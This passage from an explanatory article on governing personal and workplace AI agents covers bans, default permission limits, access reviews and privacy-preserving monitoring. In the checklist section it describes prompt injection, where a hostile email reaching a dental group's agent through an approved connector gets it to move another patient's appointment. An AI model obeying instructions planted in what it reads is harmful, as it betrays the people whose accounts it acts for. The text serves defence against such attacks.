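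An outright ban on personal agents, which Gartner's early advice on OpenClaw implied, is hard to enforce. A company can remove the program from its own computers, but a ban has less effect on a personal laptop or a service in Meta's cloud. Balilti recommends offering employees an approved alternative with access limits and logs. That is also a sales argument, but employees who have a good approved tool have less reason to hide another one. Companies on OpenAI's Enterprise plan have a different problem, because Dots are on by default and may be available before anyone has reviewed them.

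Employees have their own reasons for not connecting work accounts to a personal agent. They could lose their job if the agent leaks a customer's file, and an investigation might require them to hand over the agent's history, including private conversations. Anyone who wants to use a personal agent for work should first get the employer's written permission.

### What each side should borrow

Consumers would benefit most from independent tests, since it makes no sense for every household to test the same agent separately. A consumer organisation or regulator could test each major agent with an adaptive attacker, publish the results for the finished product, and repeat the test when the model changes. The tests could also cover mistakes the agent makes without being attacked.

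Default limits would help people who never open the settings. Well-run companies start an account with no access and add what it needs. Makers could do the same for consumers by making every connector read-only at first, giving each new permission an end date, and setting a low spending cap. Owners could still choose to raise the limits. With an end date, Matt Robb's "always allow" permission for his marketplace account might have expired before a stranger came to his door.

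Some owners already treat an agent like an employee. 1Password's *It's Moltbot* describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on a main laptop and became alarmed at how much it could access. The customer moved it to a separate Mac mini with its own email address and its own password-manager account, "as if it were a new hire". 1Password sells password managers, so it has an interest in agents having accounts, but an owner can get most of the benefit with an old computer and a free email address. Token Security offers companies a one-page form for reviewing every agent's access each quarter, with the choices "keep", "narrow" and "revoke". A household could do the same review in ten minutes.

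Companies should pay more attention to harm to individuals. A company's assessment often adds up fines, lost sales and hours of downtime, and one leaked address barely changes the total. If the address belongs to a patient hiding from a violent former partner, the harm could be worse than anything else on the list. The dental group should therefore consider how badly a leak could harm a single patient, as well as how many patients it could affect.

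Monitoring can itself harm people, because a company that records everything an agent reads will also record private messages from employees and customers. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that preserves users' privacy as an open research problem. Until that problem is solved, a company can record which tools an agent used and where it sent data, and keep the full text only for actions that could do serious damage.

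### The limits of a longer checklist

A company can complete every step of its procedure and still have an agent that follows instructions in a hostile email. The email arrives through an approved connector. The agent reads it under its own identity, uses a permission it needs for its job, and leaves a complete log. If the dental group's agent is allowed to move appointments, a stranger's email might get it to move someone else's appointment, and identity checks wouldn't catch the change because the right agent made it.

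The official guidance covers prompt injection and recommends filters and tests for it, along with dozens of other measures. An assessor may mistakenly treat all these measures as equally important. A company that has adopted 95 of 100 measures looks well protected, but the missing five may include the only one that would have stopped an attack. A company can demand more evidence than a household can, but no reliable test exists yet. The agencies warn that methods for evaluating agents are still immature and only partly reflect real use.

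The Forum likewise advises against relying on detection alone, and favours limits outside the model's reasoning that hostile text can't override. It also warns that people who click through approval requests may create only an illusion of oversight. A company's approver may also not know what a normal request looks like. An accounts clerk may never have met the supplier whose bank details have changed, whereas a tenant who has rented from the same landlord for eight years might well call to check.

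A household also has far less to coordinate. It can disconnect a smart lock without a committee's approval, and it can finish its access list in an evening and revise it the next morning. For an owner with five connectors, removing two may reduce risk more than anything on a company's checklist.
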